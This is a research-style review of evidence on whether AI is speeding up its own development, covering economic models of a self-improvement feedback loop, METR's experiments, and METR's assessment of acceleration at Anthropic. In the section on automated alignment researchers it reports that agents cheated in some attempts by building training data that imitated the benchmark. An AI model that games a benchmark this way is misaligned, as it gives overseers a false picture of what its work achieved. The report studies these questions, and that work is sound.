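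The r in the table is already reduced to account for the importance of experiments, so it corresponds to a·r in the earlier discussion of scarce compute. Its range is based on the historical estimates, with a further adjustment for AI systems becoming smarter over time. This range implies about a 60% chance that progress accelerates after the initial jump.

The distance to the limits is the least certain input. Davidson and Houlden estimate that an AI system trained with 10²⁸ operations, and capable of doing all AI research, would learn about ten thousand times less efficiently than a person. That gap accounts for four factors of ten of the distance, and the remaining two to twelve come from guesses about how far AI could surpass human learning with better data and algorithms.

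As software approaches its limit, r falls by the same amount with every doubling, until it reaches zero. The time each doubling takes follows from the current r:

next doubling time = current doubling time × 2^(p·(1/r − 1))

The exponent p is λ·a, the percentage by which research speeds up when research labour rises by 1%. Each doubling takes less time than the last as long as r is above 1. r drops below 1 after a sixth of the doublings between the starting point and the limit if it starts at 1.2, and after half of them if it starts at 2.

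This example uses values near the medians. Davidson and Houlden assume that software has recently been doubling every three months, so an eightfold speed-up makes the first doubling take about 11 days. With a p of about 0.3, 900 times the labour produces an eightfold speed-up. If the limit is ten factors of ten away, the doubling time shrinks to 10 days over the first two months, then lengthens to 26 days by the twentieth doubling. Software doubles about 22 times in the first year, equivalent to nearly three years of overall AI progress at the earlier pace.

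In this case, progress accelerates by itself, but its pace never rises more than 13% above the initial jump. If the pace had stayed at eight times the old one, the year would have brought four years of progress. The initial jump accounts for nearly all of the gain, and the feedback matters mainly because it stops the pace from falling sooner. For the acceleration to last, r would have to be higher or the limit more distant.

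Across all their simulations, Davidson and Houlden find these approximate probabilities:

| Progress at the earlier overall pace | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years or more | 60% | 40% |
| 10 years or more | 20% | 10% |

Making ten years of progress in one year requires the limits on software efficiency to be more than ten orders of magnitude away, and returns to stay high until software gets close to those limits. Making thirty years of progress in one year would require the limits to be about thirty orders of magnitude away, or a new approach to AI that makes efficiency a poor measure of progress.

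These probabilities are conditional on full automation, so they aren't forecasts for any particular year. In August 2025, METR asked experts and experienced forecasters how likely it was that effective training compute would grow three times as fast by 2029. The median answer was 20% among the experts and 8% among the forecasters, Cunningham and colleagues report. Respondents also had to allow for the possibility that full automation wouldn't come by then.

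Holding compute fixed makes the simulation conservative, since real companies would probably keep adding chips. But Davidson and Houlden make a more optimistic assumption about how labour and experiments combine. They set ρ to 0, which puts no limit on how much extra labour can speed up research. With ρ at −0.2 and equal weights, 900 times the labour would still speed up research about tenfold, so their initial jump would survive. But unless the company also made its experiments more efficient, adding labour could then speed up research by only another factor of three. The basic simulation also lets each improvement feed back immediately, whereas Ord argues that the time a cycle takes limits how explosive growth can become. Davidson and Houlden's broad conclusion held when they tested a variant in which the AI systems train new models from scratch and use part of the efficiency gains to shorten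 those training runs.

### Cheaper AI researchers and more capable ones

In Tadepalli's model, progress runs away only if AI keeps taking over more research tasks and keeps needing less compute for each. Tadepalli calls these two improvements capability and efficiency, and calculates a separate return for each. Both returns must exceed 1 for progress to run away.

The efficiency return is the same ratio of growth rates as in the historical estimates of r. Tadepalli combines four estimates of efficiency growth to get a gain of about 2.5-fold a year. Staff at leading laboratories grew about 2.4-fold a year, so the return is 1.07. A drop of about 7% would take it below the threshold.

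The four pooled estimates differ widely when taken separately. The one based on the falling cost of running models that reach a fixed score on graduate-level science questions would give returns of 1.36. The one based on the compute needed to train language models would give 1.15, and the one from computer vision would give 1.07. The fourth counts only improvements that work equally well at every scale, and it gives 0.10. The first estimate is the most relevant, because the cost of running models determines how many AI researchers a company can run. However, it is based on a small set of openly available models over less than two years.

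Capability is harder to measure, because nobody has a complete list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli instead uses METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, at which an AI model succeeds half the time. This horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. The lengths of METR's tasks suggest that with each doubling, AI becomes able to do about 60% of the remaining work, so if people still did 40% of the work before a doubling, they would do 16% after it. Tadepalli attributes 46% of the horizon's growth to software and counts only that share, because compute would not increase in a purely software-driven explosion. The resulting capability return is 3.45.

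That number leaves a lot of room for error. With the other inputs unchanged, the horizon could double as slowly as every 15 months and still meet the condition. The OpenAI records that Naam cites raise a more serious doubt. If the length of real research tasks that AI can do alone isn't growing, the capability condition fails whatever the results on METR's tests. Seven months of records from one company can't establish that the length isn't growing, but they are a reason to trust the capability return less than its size suggests.

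To combine the uncertainties, Tadepalli drew all the inputs at random 200,000 times. Both conditions held in 49% of the draws. Only the capability condition held in another 37%, only the efficiency condition in 7%, and neither in the remaining 7%. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an explosion, because the figure depends on ranges chosen to cover the published evidence.

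The draws are more useful for identifying which inputs we most need to know. Learning the true rate of efficiency growth would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, while learning all the other inputs together would remove 24%. Progress never ran away in the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency growth, but it did in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

Adding experimental compute, which the model leaves out, could change the result a great deal. If thinking and experiments had equal weight with ρ at 0, and better algorithms didn't let the same chips run more useful experiments, the efficiency return would have to exceed 2 for an explosion. Given the spread that Tadepalli reports, only about 8% of draws would exceed that. The model also leaves out an explosion driven by superhuman judgement about which experiments to run, which would shift the result in the other direction.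 It counts such judgement only as a gain in efficiency on tasks AI can already do.

### Forecasting by milestones

Superhuman judgement is central to the forecasts of the AI Futures Project, the group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*. Davidson and Houlden describe the project's method as depending less on r and more on how long people would need to develop superhuman AI without AI's help. The forecasters then estimate how much AI would speed up the work at each stage. They estimate a factor of 5 once AI matches the best human programmers, and 417 once it surpasses the best researchers.

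A step that would take people 20 years takes four years at five times the human pace, and about two and a half weeks at 417 times. Under this method, progress accelerates whenever the speed-up grows faster than the difficulty of the next step. If the speed-up rose from five to 417 times but the next step would take people 83 times as long, the pace of progress would stay the same. So the forecast still depends on how quickly research gets harder, which the forecasters express as years of human work. Those years are difficult to estimate for systems nobody has built. By Davidson and Houlden's rough calculation, their own simulation gives about a 20% chance of an explosion faster than the project's median scenario.

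The project issued new timelines in November 2026. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz disagrees with it about how soon AI could fully automate AI research, and puts the chance of such a system in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. But the date of full automation doesn't determine whether progress would then keep accelerating or stabilize.

### Whether a middle pace would last

A loop too weak to sustain acceleration still multiplies the efficiency growth that comes from adding chips and staff. By the earlier formula for partly automated research, the multiplier is 1/(1 − strength). At a strength of 0.56, efficiency eventually grows about 2.3 times as fast as it would without the loop, if the elasticities stay constant and outside inputs keep growing. It grows faster still if larger training runs also make AI a better researcher. Naam's gap implies a strength of 0.1 to 0.2,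 which would speed up growth by only 11% to 25%.

Cunningham and colleagues expect each new ECI point to add more to research productivity than the last. If they are right, the middle pace will rise from 2.3 times towards the threshold unless a shortage of chips, data or good ideas stops it.

Both September estimates predate the most important recent evidence. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that in November 2026, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, mainly because of AI. In Cunningham and colleagues' condition, this would change the middle term, the response of research effort to capability. Their 9% estimate of that term rests on what staff said about their own productivity, and a measured change in the pace of progress would be a better basis. A doubled pace doesn't by itself put the term above 15%, because the condition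 depends on how much the next point of capability adds to research effort.

The same evidence would affect Tadepalli's returns in both directions. Faster progress in efficiency would raise the efficiency return. But Tadepalli measures research effort by counting people. If AI has been adding a lot of effort, total effort has grown faster than that count, and both returns are lower.

| Model | Main result | Input that matters most | Can a middle pace last? |
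|---|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues | The loop has about 0.56 of the strength it needs | Research productivity gained per ECI point | Yes, at about 2.3 times the pace without the loop, if its strength stops rising and chips and staff keep growing |
| Naam | The loop has 0.1 to 0.2 of the strength it needs | How quickly returns diminish | Yes, at 1.1 to 1.25 times the pace without the loop, on the same conditions |
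| Davidson and Houlden | About a 60% chance of three or more years' progress in the first year after full automation | Distance to the limits of software | Not with fixed compute, since progress slows as software nears its limits |
| Tadepalli | Progress runs away in 49% of draws | Yearly growth in efficiency | Possibly in the other 51%, if chips and staff keep growing |
| AI Futures Project | Research speeds up 417-fold once AI surpasses the best researchers | Years of human work that each step would need | Only if each step gets harder as fast as AI speeds up the research |

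## Controlled experiments: what AI does to research tasks

Most of these models depend on how much more research gets done when AI improves, which is the input with the least evidence. Surveys can't determine it, because staff don't see how long the same work would have taken without AI. Experimenters can estimate it better by randomly choosing who uses which AI, or by giving people and AI systems the same problem.

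### Trials with developers

Between February and June 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with experienced open-source developers. The developers listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. According to METR (2026), tasks took 19% longer with AI than without it (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The trial measured how much time people need for programming, which is one part of the link from AI capability to research effort. It is now mainly of historical interest because it tested the tools of early 2025.

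METR started a larger trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. AI now shortened tasks by 18% for the ten developers who had taken part in the first trial, and by 4% for the 47 newcomers. Both confidence intervals include zero, ranging from 38% shorter to 9% longer for the returning developers and from 15% shorter to 9% longer for the newcomers.

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) think the real speed-up is larger and no longer trust the design, for reasons they give in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. More developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% told METR that they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and one avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20 hours.

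Suppose a developer has two tasks. One takes 10 hours with or without AI, and the other takes 20 hours without AI but 2 hours with it. AI cuts the total from 30 hours to 12, but if the developer submits only the 10-hour task, the trial will show no effect.

METR had also reduced the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably drove more people away. Developers who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to report how long each task had taken. METR thinks AI probably sped developers up by early 2026, but considers its data very weak evidence of how much. Only a minority of developers and tasks seem to be missing from the data, which limits the bias, but the missing developers are probably the heaviest users of AI.

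METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that avoids much of this problem, because participants didn't choose their own tasks or have to work without AI. METR randomly assigned each participant one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, and gave everyone eight hours of working time to make the same fine-tuning script run faster. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

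This is close to the quantity needed for Cunningham and colleagues' model. A 1.8-fold gain would meet their threshold of about 15% per ECI point if Fable 5 scored no more than about four points above Opus 4.6. But the pilot measured savings in human time. If labour has a weight of a third in research, research effort rises only 1.2-fold, and the two models could be no more than about one and a half points apart to meet the threshold. The pilot also used a single task whose result is easy to measure, so the gain may be smaller for other research tasks.

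### The NanoGPT speedrun

In these trials, people worked with AI. To find out what AI can add alone, METR (2026) used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Contestants must use eight Nvidia H100 chips and train the model to a fixed prediction error, but they can choose the training method. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contributors' 82 successive improvements cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two, a 33-fold speed-up.

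METR estimated the human effort by interviewing two leading contributors and using an AI model to assess the work behind each change. The early records mostly came from importing known techniques and took little work. After that, each 1% improvement took about 16 hours of work, or about $2,500 at $150 an hour.

This effort stayed roughly constant while the training time fell from three minutes to one and a half. That would mean ideas weren't getting harder to find, so r would be high enough for a runaway loop if AI did all the work. METR doubts that the pattern would hold over a wider range. Its estimate of 1,650 hours for all contributors also leaves out a lot of effort. One contributor spent about 500 hours over a year thinking and talking about ideas.

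METR then let six AI models work alone, starting from record 78, which trains the language model in about 86 seconds. Each could spend up to $10,000 over five days on its own running costs and on experiments. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 found no speed-up that METR could confirm by repeating the measurements. Claude Opus 4.8 achieved the largest speed-up, about 1.5%, and GPT-5.5 achieved about 1%. METR estimated that $10,000 of human work would have produced a speed-up of about 4%.

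At small budgets, however, AI achieved more than people for the same money. METR calculates an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an agent and a person achieve the same improvement. For Opus 4.8, it was about $3,300. This figure depends heavily on the cost of human work, which is uncertain. The horizon would be $120 if each 1% improvement by people cost $1,000, and $14,400 if it cost $10,000.

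The experiment tests the link from AI labour to better algorithms. The agents' returns diminished much faster than people's did. METR attributes this to agents being able to find only certain kinds of improvement, so that running more agents uses up those kinds sooner without adding others. GPT-5.5 tried about 650 variants, most of them different combinations of a few settings. The contest's maintainer called the agents' changes "mostly fiddling with knobs", although he thought one, a faster way of loading data, was very good. He would have accepted changes that produced about 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and half of GPT-5.5's.

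Even simple changes can add up to a large speed-up, though. In an earlier analysis of the first 77 records, METR (2026) found that shallow and moderately difficult ideas accounted for about 21-fold of the 31-fold speed-up at the time, leaving a factor of only about 1.5 for deeper ideas. But many of the simple changes used techniques that other researchers had already developed, so the work done on the speedrun did not include the research behind them.

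There are three reasons not to conclude too much from the agents' small gains. Record 78 already contained improvements by AI, so some of the ideas that agents are good at finding had been used. METR's set-up was also inefficient, with experiments making up 70–90% of the cost in most runs. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* points out that METR didn't test Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Opus 5, which were newer than any of the six models it did test.

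### Large gains from unoptimised code

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports much larger numbers from a similar task, which the company gives each new model. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up.

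The starting code probably explains most of the difference between 52-fold and 1.5%. Contributors to the speedrun had already made most of the easy improvements before METR's agents began, while Anthropic's code evidently leaves a lot to improve. Anthropic warns that the size of the speed-up depends on the starting code and should not be read as a speed-up of real training.

The change from threefold to 52-fold is more informative, because every model starts from the same code. AI has quickly become much better at finding improvements where many exist. But a second attempt on the improved code wouldn't bring another factor of 52. Skilled engineers have probably spent years improving the training code that a leading laboratory uses every day, so that code is more like record 78.

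### Automated alignment researchers

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AI agents more of the research process. The study covered ten alignment failures, which are ways AI systems fail to behave as people intend, such as deception or agreeing with a user's false beliefs. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours reading the literature, proposing and testing training methods, and sharing their results. Each test allowed about 30 minutes of training on one chip.

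The agents' methods reduced all ten failures, including on benchmarks the agents had never seen. The gains also carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. So AI labour can produce new training methods that work outside the conditions in which they were developed.

For comparison, 28 experienced researchers each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. They covered seven of the ten failures, and in all seven the AI agents' best method beat the best human one, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching by the agents. But the researchers had to submit their ideas without seeing any results, while the agents could learn from about 150 scored attempts, so Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison.

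Having more attempts would help even if the agents learned nothing from them. If 150 methods were equally good and their scores differed only through random noise, the best would score about 2.6 standard deviations above the average. The best of four, roughly the number of human ideas per failure, would score about one standard deviation above. Some of the agents' lead is therefore probably noise, but their ability to make many attempts cheaply is a real advantage. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, compared with $150 for a researcher, not counting the chips used for training.

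Chen and colleagues also started 30 runs from human ideas and compared them with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The human ideas didn't improve the results, which suggests that human guidance adds little once people have decided how to score success. That decision was important, because when agents optimised a single benchmark instead of several, their methods didn't generalise. The agents also cheated in 2.4% of 1,601 attempts, for instance by building training data that imitated the benchmark.

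### Research without a score

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on questions that had no score to improve. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers, one on the personas that language models adopt and the other on detecting when data in tables has changed in character. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days to write a paper on each question, with $3,000 to run the model, further credits for experiments and full web access. The original authors then graded the agents' papers as they would conference submissions.

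Both authors rejected the agents' papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents did much better at the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments and solved all but one of the technical problems they met, although nine of the 11 colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck on errors.

The agents failed mainly in their judgement. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both began with reasonable hypotheses, close to the authors' own, and abandoned them after tests too small to justify it. When AI reviewers criticised the research design, the agents added caveats to their papers instead of changing the design. Both left more than half of their model budget unspent, so a larger supply of AI labour probably wouldn't have helped.

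The sample was only two papers, and the graders knew that AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. But the papers were bad enough that bias is unlikely to explain the rejections, and a repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol produced similar failures. The result's importance for AI progress is less clear, because Kirgis and colleagues don't know how much of the work at leading companies is open-ended.

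### Why checkable tasks may be a poor guide

When a task has a score, an agent can try hundreds of changes and keep whatever works. A choice of research direction may take months to show results, and a researcher who abandons a direction usually never learns what it would have achieved. Developers can also train models much more easily on tasks that can be checked automatically, so we should expect AI to improve on those tasks first.

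Mistakes are also harder to catch in work that has no simple check. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that automated research of this kind could look convincing and still contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice. In Burtsev's model, such errors would lower χ, the share of each gain that reaches the next AI system. Most benchmarks mainly test software engineering and not the choice of ideas, as Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, so they wouldn't reveal the problem.

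Anthropic has tried to test research judgement directly. It found 129 moments in its researchers' work with Claude where the researcher took a detour, and had several Claude models propose the next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session turned out, compared each proposal with the researcher's choice. It rated the proposal better 51% of the time for Opus 4.5 (November 2025) and 64% of the time for Mythos Preview (April 2026).

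This is evidence that the models improved, but not that they choose better than researchers do, because Anthropic deliberately picked moments where the researcher's choice was weak. At 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. If the two kinds of moment were equally common, a model that won 64% of the time at the first kind and 20% at the second would win 42% overall.

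Anthropic argues that judgement may matter less than this suggests, because most AI progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and breakthroughs are years apart. It adds that research taste may be another skill that AI lacks at first and later learns. Kirgis and colleagues describe one way AI could learn it. If AI reviewers could reliably recognise good research, developers could train agents on their verdicts, and open-ended research would become more like a task with a score. The agents' own reviews never accepted either paper, but since both were bad, we can't tell whether they would have recognised a good one.

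Newer models haven't clearly closed the gap. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) answers "No", based on early evidence from a test called InnovationEval. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard that Epoch AI expects of an employee. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the abilities most relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure, so negative results could go out of date quickly.

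### Testing the limits of compute

None of these experiments set out to measure how much a shortage of chips limits research, which would require varying compute while holding labour fixed. METR came close by accident when it gave its speedrun agents four machines instead of one. The agents spent their budget about twice as fast and seemed slightly more ambitious, but METR didn't measure how much the extra machines improved the results.

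Cunningham and colleagues propose giving research teams random amounts of labour and compute, which would be a proper test. A cheaper version would only take chips away. In the production function used earlier, research effort doubles when labour and compute both double. A team with a hundredth of its usual chips therefore produces a hundredth as much research effort as a team with all its chips and a hundred times the labour. By measuring how much the cut slows research, we could work out how much a hundredfold increase in AI labour would speed it up.

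The table shows the results for equal weights. As before, ρ measures how easily thinking can replace experiments.

| ρ | Slowdown with a hundredth of the chips | Speed-up with 100 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10-fold | 10-fold |
| −0.2 | 17-fold | 6-fold |
| −0.4 | 26-fold | 3.9-fold |
| −1 | 50-fold | 2-fold |

These slowdowns differ enough that even a fairly small experiment might distinguish them. The teams would need time to adapt, since methods that work well with many chips may work badly with few. The experimenters would also have to check whether the resulting ideas work in the largest models, which requires training runs that few organisations can afford.

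The speedrun offers some informal evidence on this. The two contributors whom METR interviewed had each spent only about $3,000 to $4,000 on computing for all their records, and one said, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute." Muon, an optimiser that came out of the contest, later helped train the much larger models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, so cheap experiments can produce ideas that work at scale. But a full run in the contest takes less than two minutes, so its contributors never faced the shortage of computing power that matters at a leading laboratory.

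In an experiment at Anthropic, Claude agents worked on how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the gap between poor and ideal supervision, whereas two researchers had closed 23% in about a week. But the agents' result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

No AI company appears to have published a randomised trial of research under restricted compute. METR (2026) evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 on a constrained version of the speedrun, but testing one model under one set of limits can't show what happens when the limits change. AI companies are best placed to run a randomised trial, because they already decide how much compute each team gets and could randomise part of that allocation.

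## Records and surveys from the laboratories

Until a company runs such a trial, the best substitute is the records companies keep of their own research. These records cover real work on the largest models, including models outsiders never get to use. But many things changed at once while companies were collecting them, so they are better evidence of how fast progress has been than of what caused it.

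### METR's access to Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, is a study of laboratory records. METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, doing the work of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's list of the data it saw, which includes benchmark scores for unreleased models, past measurements of algorithmic efficiency, training compute, headcount and spending on AI agents. Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR did not ask to try the unreleased models.

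In exchange, Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public. METR submitted about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. The redactions matter here because outsiders with yearly figures for algorithmic progress and research effort could estimate r for a period in which AI was already doing much of the work. None of the historical estimates cover such a period.

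Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, he argued that the redacted details are commercially sensitive and would show other companies how to go faster. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the following weeks.

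Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement. METR took no payment, though it had free use of Anthropic's models. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work. METR also acknowledges that it could lose access in future if it criticises redactions. In METR's favour, its conclusion went against its expectations. It had thought a marked acceleration would be surprising, because returns diminish and progress depends heavily on compute.

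### How firm the doubling is

Most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This applies to well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a result that can be checked. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true factor were closer to 1.3 or 3. That range reflects the team's judgement rather than a statistical calculation, though some accounts, including Mowshowitz's, present it as a confidence interval.

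The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the ECI, the AECI. METR estimates that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR's other description of this speedup, that the past year brought as much benchmark progress as the two years before it.

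That interval understates the uncertainty because, as Brinsa explains, it covers only the error in each model's score. When METR changed its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which would leave almost nothing to explain, to 2.9. Most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

The estimate also falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, in which case 1.9 probably exaggerates the acceleration. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, which would make the comparison misleading. We can't tell from the published evidence which explanation is right, so 1.4 deserves more attention than most press accounts gave it.

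The comparison also depends on the starting period. METR lists reasons to think that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow. If it was 20% below the company's normal pace, a rate 1.9 times as high would be only about 1.5 times normal.

METR, by contrast, had scores for unreleased models, which Epoch AI's nearly straight public trend leaves out. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, these included Models 2, 3 and 4, which finished training between July and October 2026. METR dated each unreleased model from when most Anthropic employees could first use it. Mowshowitz points out that from released models alone, one could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos Preview in April, and then continued at its old pace. The newer internal models' scores make a lasting change in pace more likely.

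METR's estimate of 1.9 is higher than the 1.7 in the system card for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 model because it includes newer models, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains. The difference could be an early sign that the pace is still rising. For example, if the pace averaged 1.7 over the first ten months and 1.9 over all twelve, it must have been about 2.9 in the last two. But the ten-month split is hypothetical, and both estimates are well within METR's interval, so the difference could easily be noise.

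An index of general ability can also miss how much a model helps AI research, which matters most for the feedback loop. Model 2, which Anthropic kept for internal use, scored only 1.5 AECI points above Mythos 5. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz calls this about a month of progress, but finds a much larger jump on a test of how well the model could stand in for Anthropic's researchers. He guesses that Anthropic didn't work on the general skills that a public product needs. If so, the AECI understates how much Model 2 helps research.

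### What Anthropic told the public

Anthropic's public estimate was more cautious than its private one. In its August 2026 risk report, the company said that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read a private version, which gave a central estimate just below two. Brinsa reports that Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true factor exceeded two. Using figures from the private report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

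METR assessed that report separately in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agrees with Anthropic that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thinks they may already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also says that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration. In an earlier review, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its claim that the risk from automated research was very low.

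The gap between 1.97 and "not yet by a factor of 2" is tiny compared with the uncertainty in either. The reporting delay is more important. Outsiders learned in November how fast research had been going in July, and by November the company had finished training at least two newer models. If progress began to run away, outsiders would learn of it several models late.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

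METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but says this number is very uncertain. It thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much AI contributed.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. This answers an objection in Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, which suggested that Mythos Preview's large jump might come from an unusually large training run, in which case later models would return to a slower pace.

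But experiments and AI researchers use computing power too, and a company could speed up its research by giving them more. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between improving capabilities and working on safety, but Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR reached a conclusion. The published evidence can't rule out a shift towards capabilities, which would speed up progress without any feedback from better AI.

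If training compute grew no faster than before, something else had to speed up by more than a factor of two. Suppose, as Davidson and Houlden do in their simulation, that compute and algorithms each contributed half of the earlier progress. Algorithmic progress then has to become three times as fast for total progress to double. If AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have made algorithmic progress about 2.6 times as fast.

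That is a large effect for AI systems that still work mainly as assistants. METR found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although researchers described "signs of life". But one told METR that researchers used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and now they try far more of them. This helps most if a lab already had enough chips to run the extra experiments and was mainly short of people to write the code.

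### Staff polls

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's employees said that the most capable internal model made them about 12 times as productive, on average, in October. The average had been about six times a few months earlier, with Mythos 5. In the survey published with Mythos Preview in April, staff had reported a fourfold increase in productivity.

METR rightly treats the polls as very weak evidence. People voted by clicking an emoji, which takes little thought, and earlier votes may influence later ones. The heaviest users of AI may also be the most likely to answer. People also used AI for a lot of work they wouldn't otherwise have attempted. A researcher who produces twelve charts instead of one is twelve times as productive at making charts, but the last eleven may have been worth very little.

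Even an accurate answer would measure one person's output, while the pace of progress also depends on experiments and training runs. The table converts uplift into overall progress using two assumptions from earlier in the report, that labour has a weight of a third in research and that algorithms account for half of all progress. A third assumption is that the pace of algorithmic progress rises in proportion to research effort.

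| Uplift | Source | Pace of algorithmic progress | Overall pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Kwa's lower bound, from code output | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 4 | Survey, April 2026 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| 6 | Poll on Mythos 5 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| 12 | Poll, October 2026 | 2.3 | 1.6 |

A twelvefold uplift, taken at face value, would make overall progress only about 1.6 times as fast. Doubling the pace would need a 27-fold uplift if nothing else had changed. METR describes the surveys and interviews as consistent with AI having doubled the pace, which is fair given how imprecise these numbers are. But the shortfall suggests that at least one of the assumptions is wrong. Labour may matter more at Anthropic than its assumed weight of a third, hiring and experimental compute may have contributed more than METR guessed, or the true acceleration may be closer to 1.5 times than to 2.

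### Merged code

Code output is easier to measure than productivity. The amount of code that a typical Anthropic engineer merged into the company's software each day was constant from 2021 to 2024. It began to rise in 2025, when Claude started to run code as well as suggest it, and rose faster in 2026, when models began to work alone for longer. By the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic says this increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

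Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, estimated what the eightfold rise implies for researchers' total output. If each line of code is as useful and as concise as before 2025, all the standard economic models he considered give a more than twofold uplift from coding agents alone. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion, and that Claude checked the mathematics but no second person did.

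A simplified version shows why code output says anything about research output. Let a researcher's output be

Q = C^a · N^(1−a)

where C is code, N is all the other work, such as choosing experiments and interpreting results, and a is the weight of code. If C rises eightfold and N stays the same, Q rises by a factor of 8^a. That is 1.5 if code has a weight of a fifth, 2 at a third and 2.8 at a half. If code and other work can't replace each other at all, the uplift is higher, because nobody could make use of eight times as much code without also doing eight times as much of everything else.

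The assumption about conciseness is the weakest part. If AI needs twice as many lines as a person for the same job, the real increase in code is fourfold, and at a weight of a third the uplift falls from 2 to 1.6. The extra code also isn't all research code. Some of it may be dashboards, tests or small tools that engineers would not have written by hand. Anthropic could check this by comparing how long code of each kind stays in use, or by counting completed experiments instead of lines.

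Kwa's figure is also a lower bound on researcher uplift, so the larger uplifts reported in the polls don't contradict it. But if the true uplift is close to 2, AI coding help accounts for only a small part of a doubled pace.

### The share of work that Claude leads

Anthropic also tracks how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads" under human supervision. It reported in September 2026 that this share had risen from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic's own models made the ratings, so a change in how those models rate the work could be mistaken for a change in the work itself.

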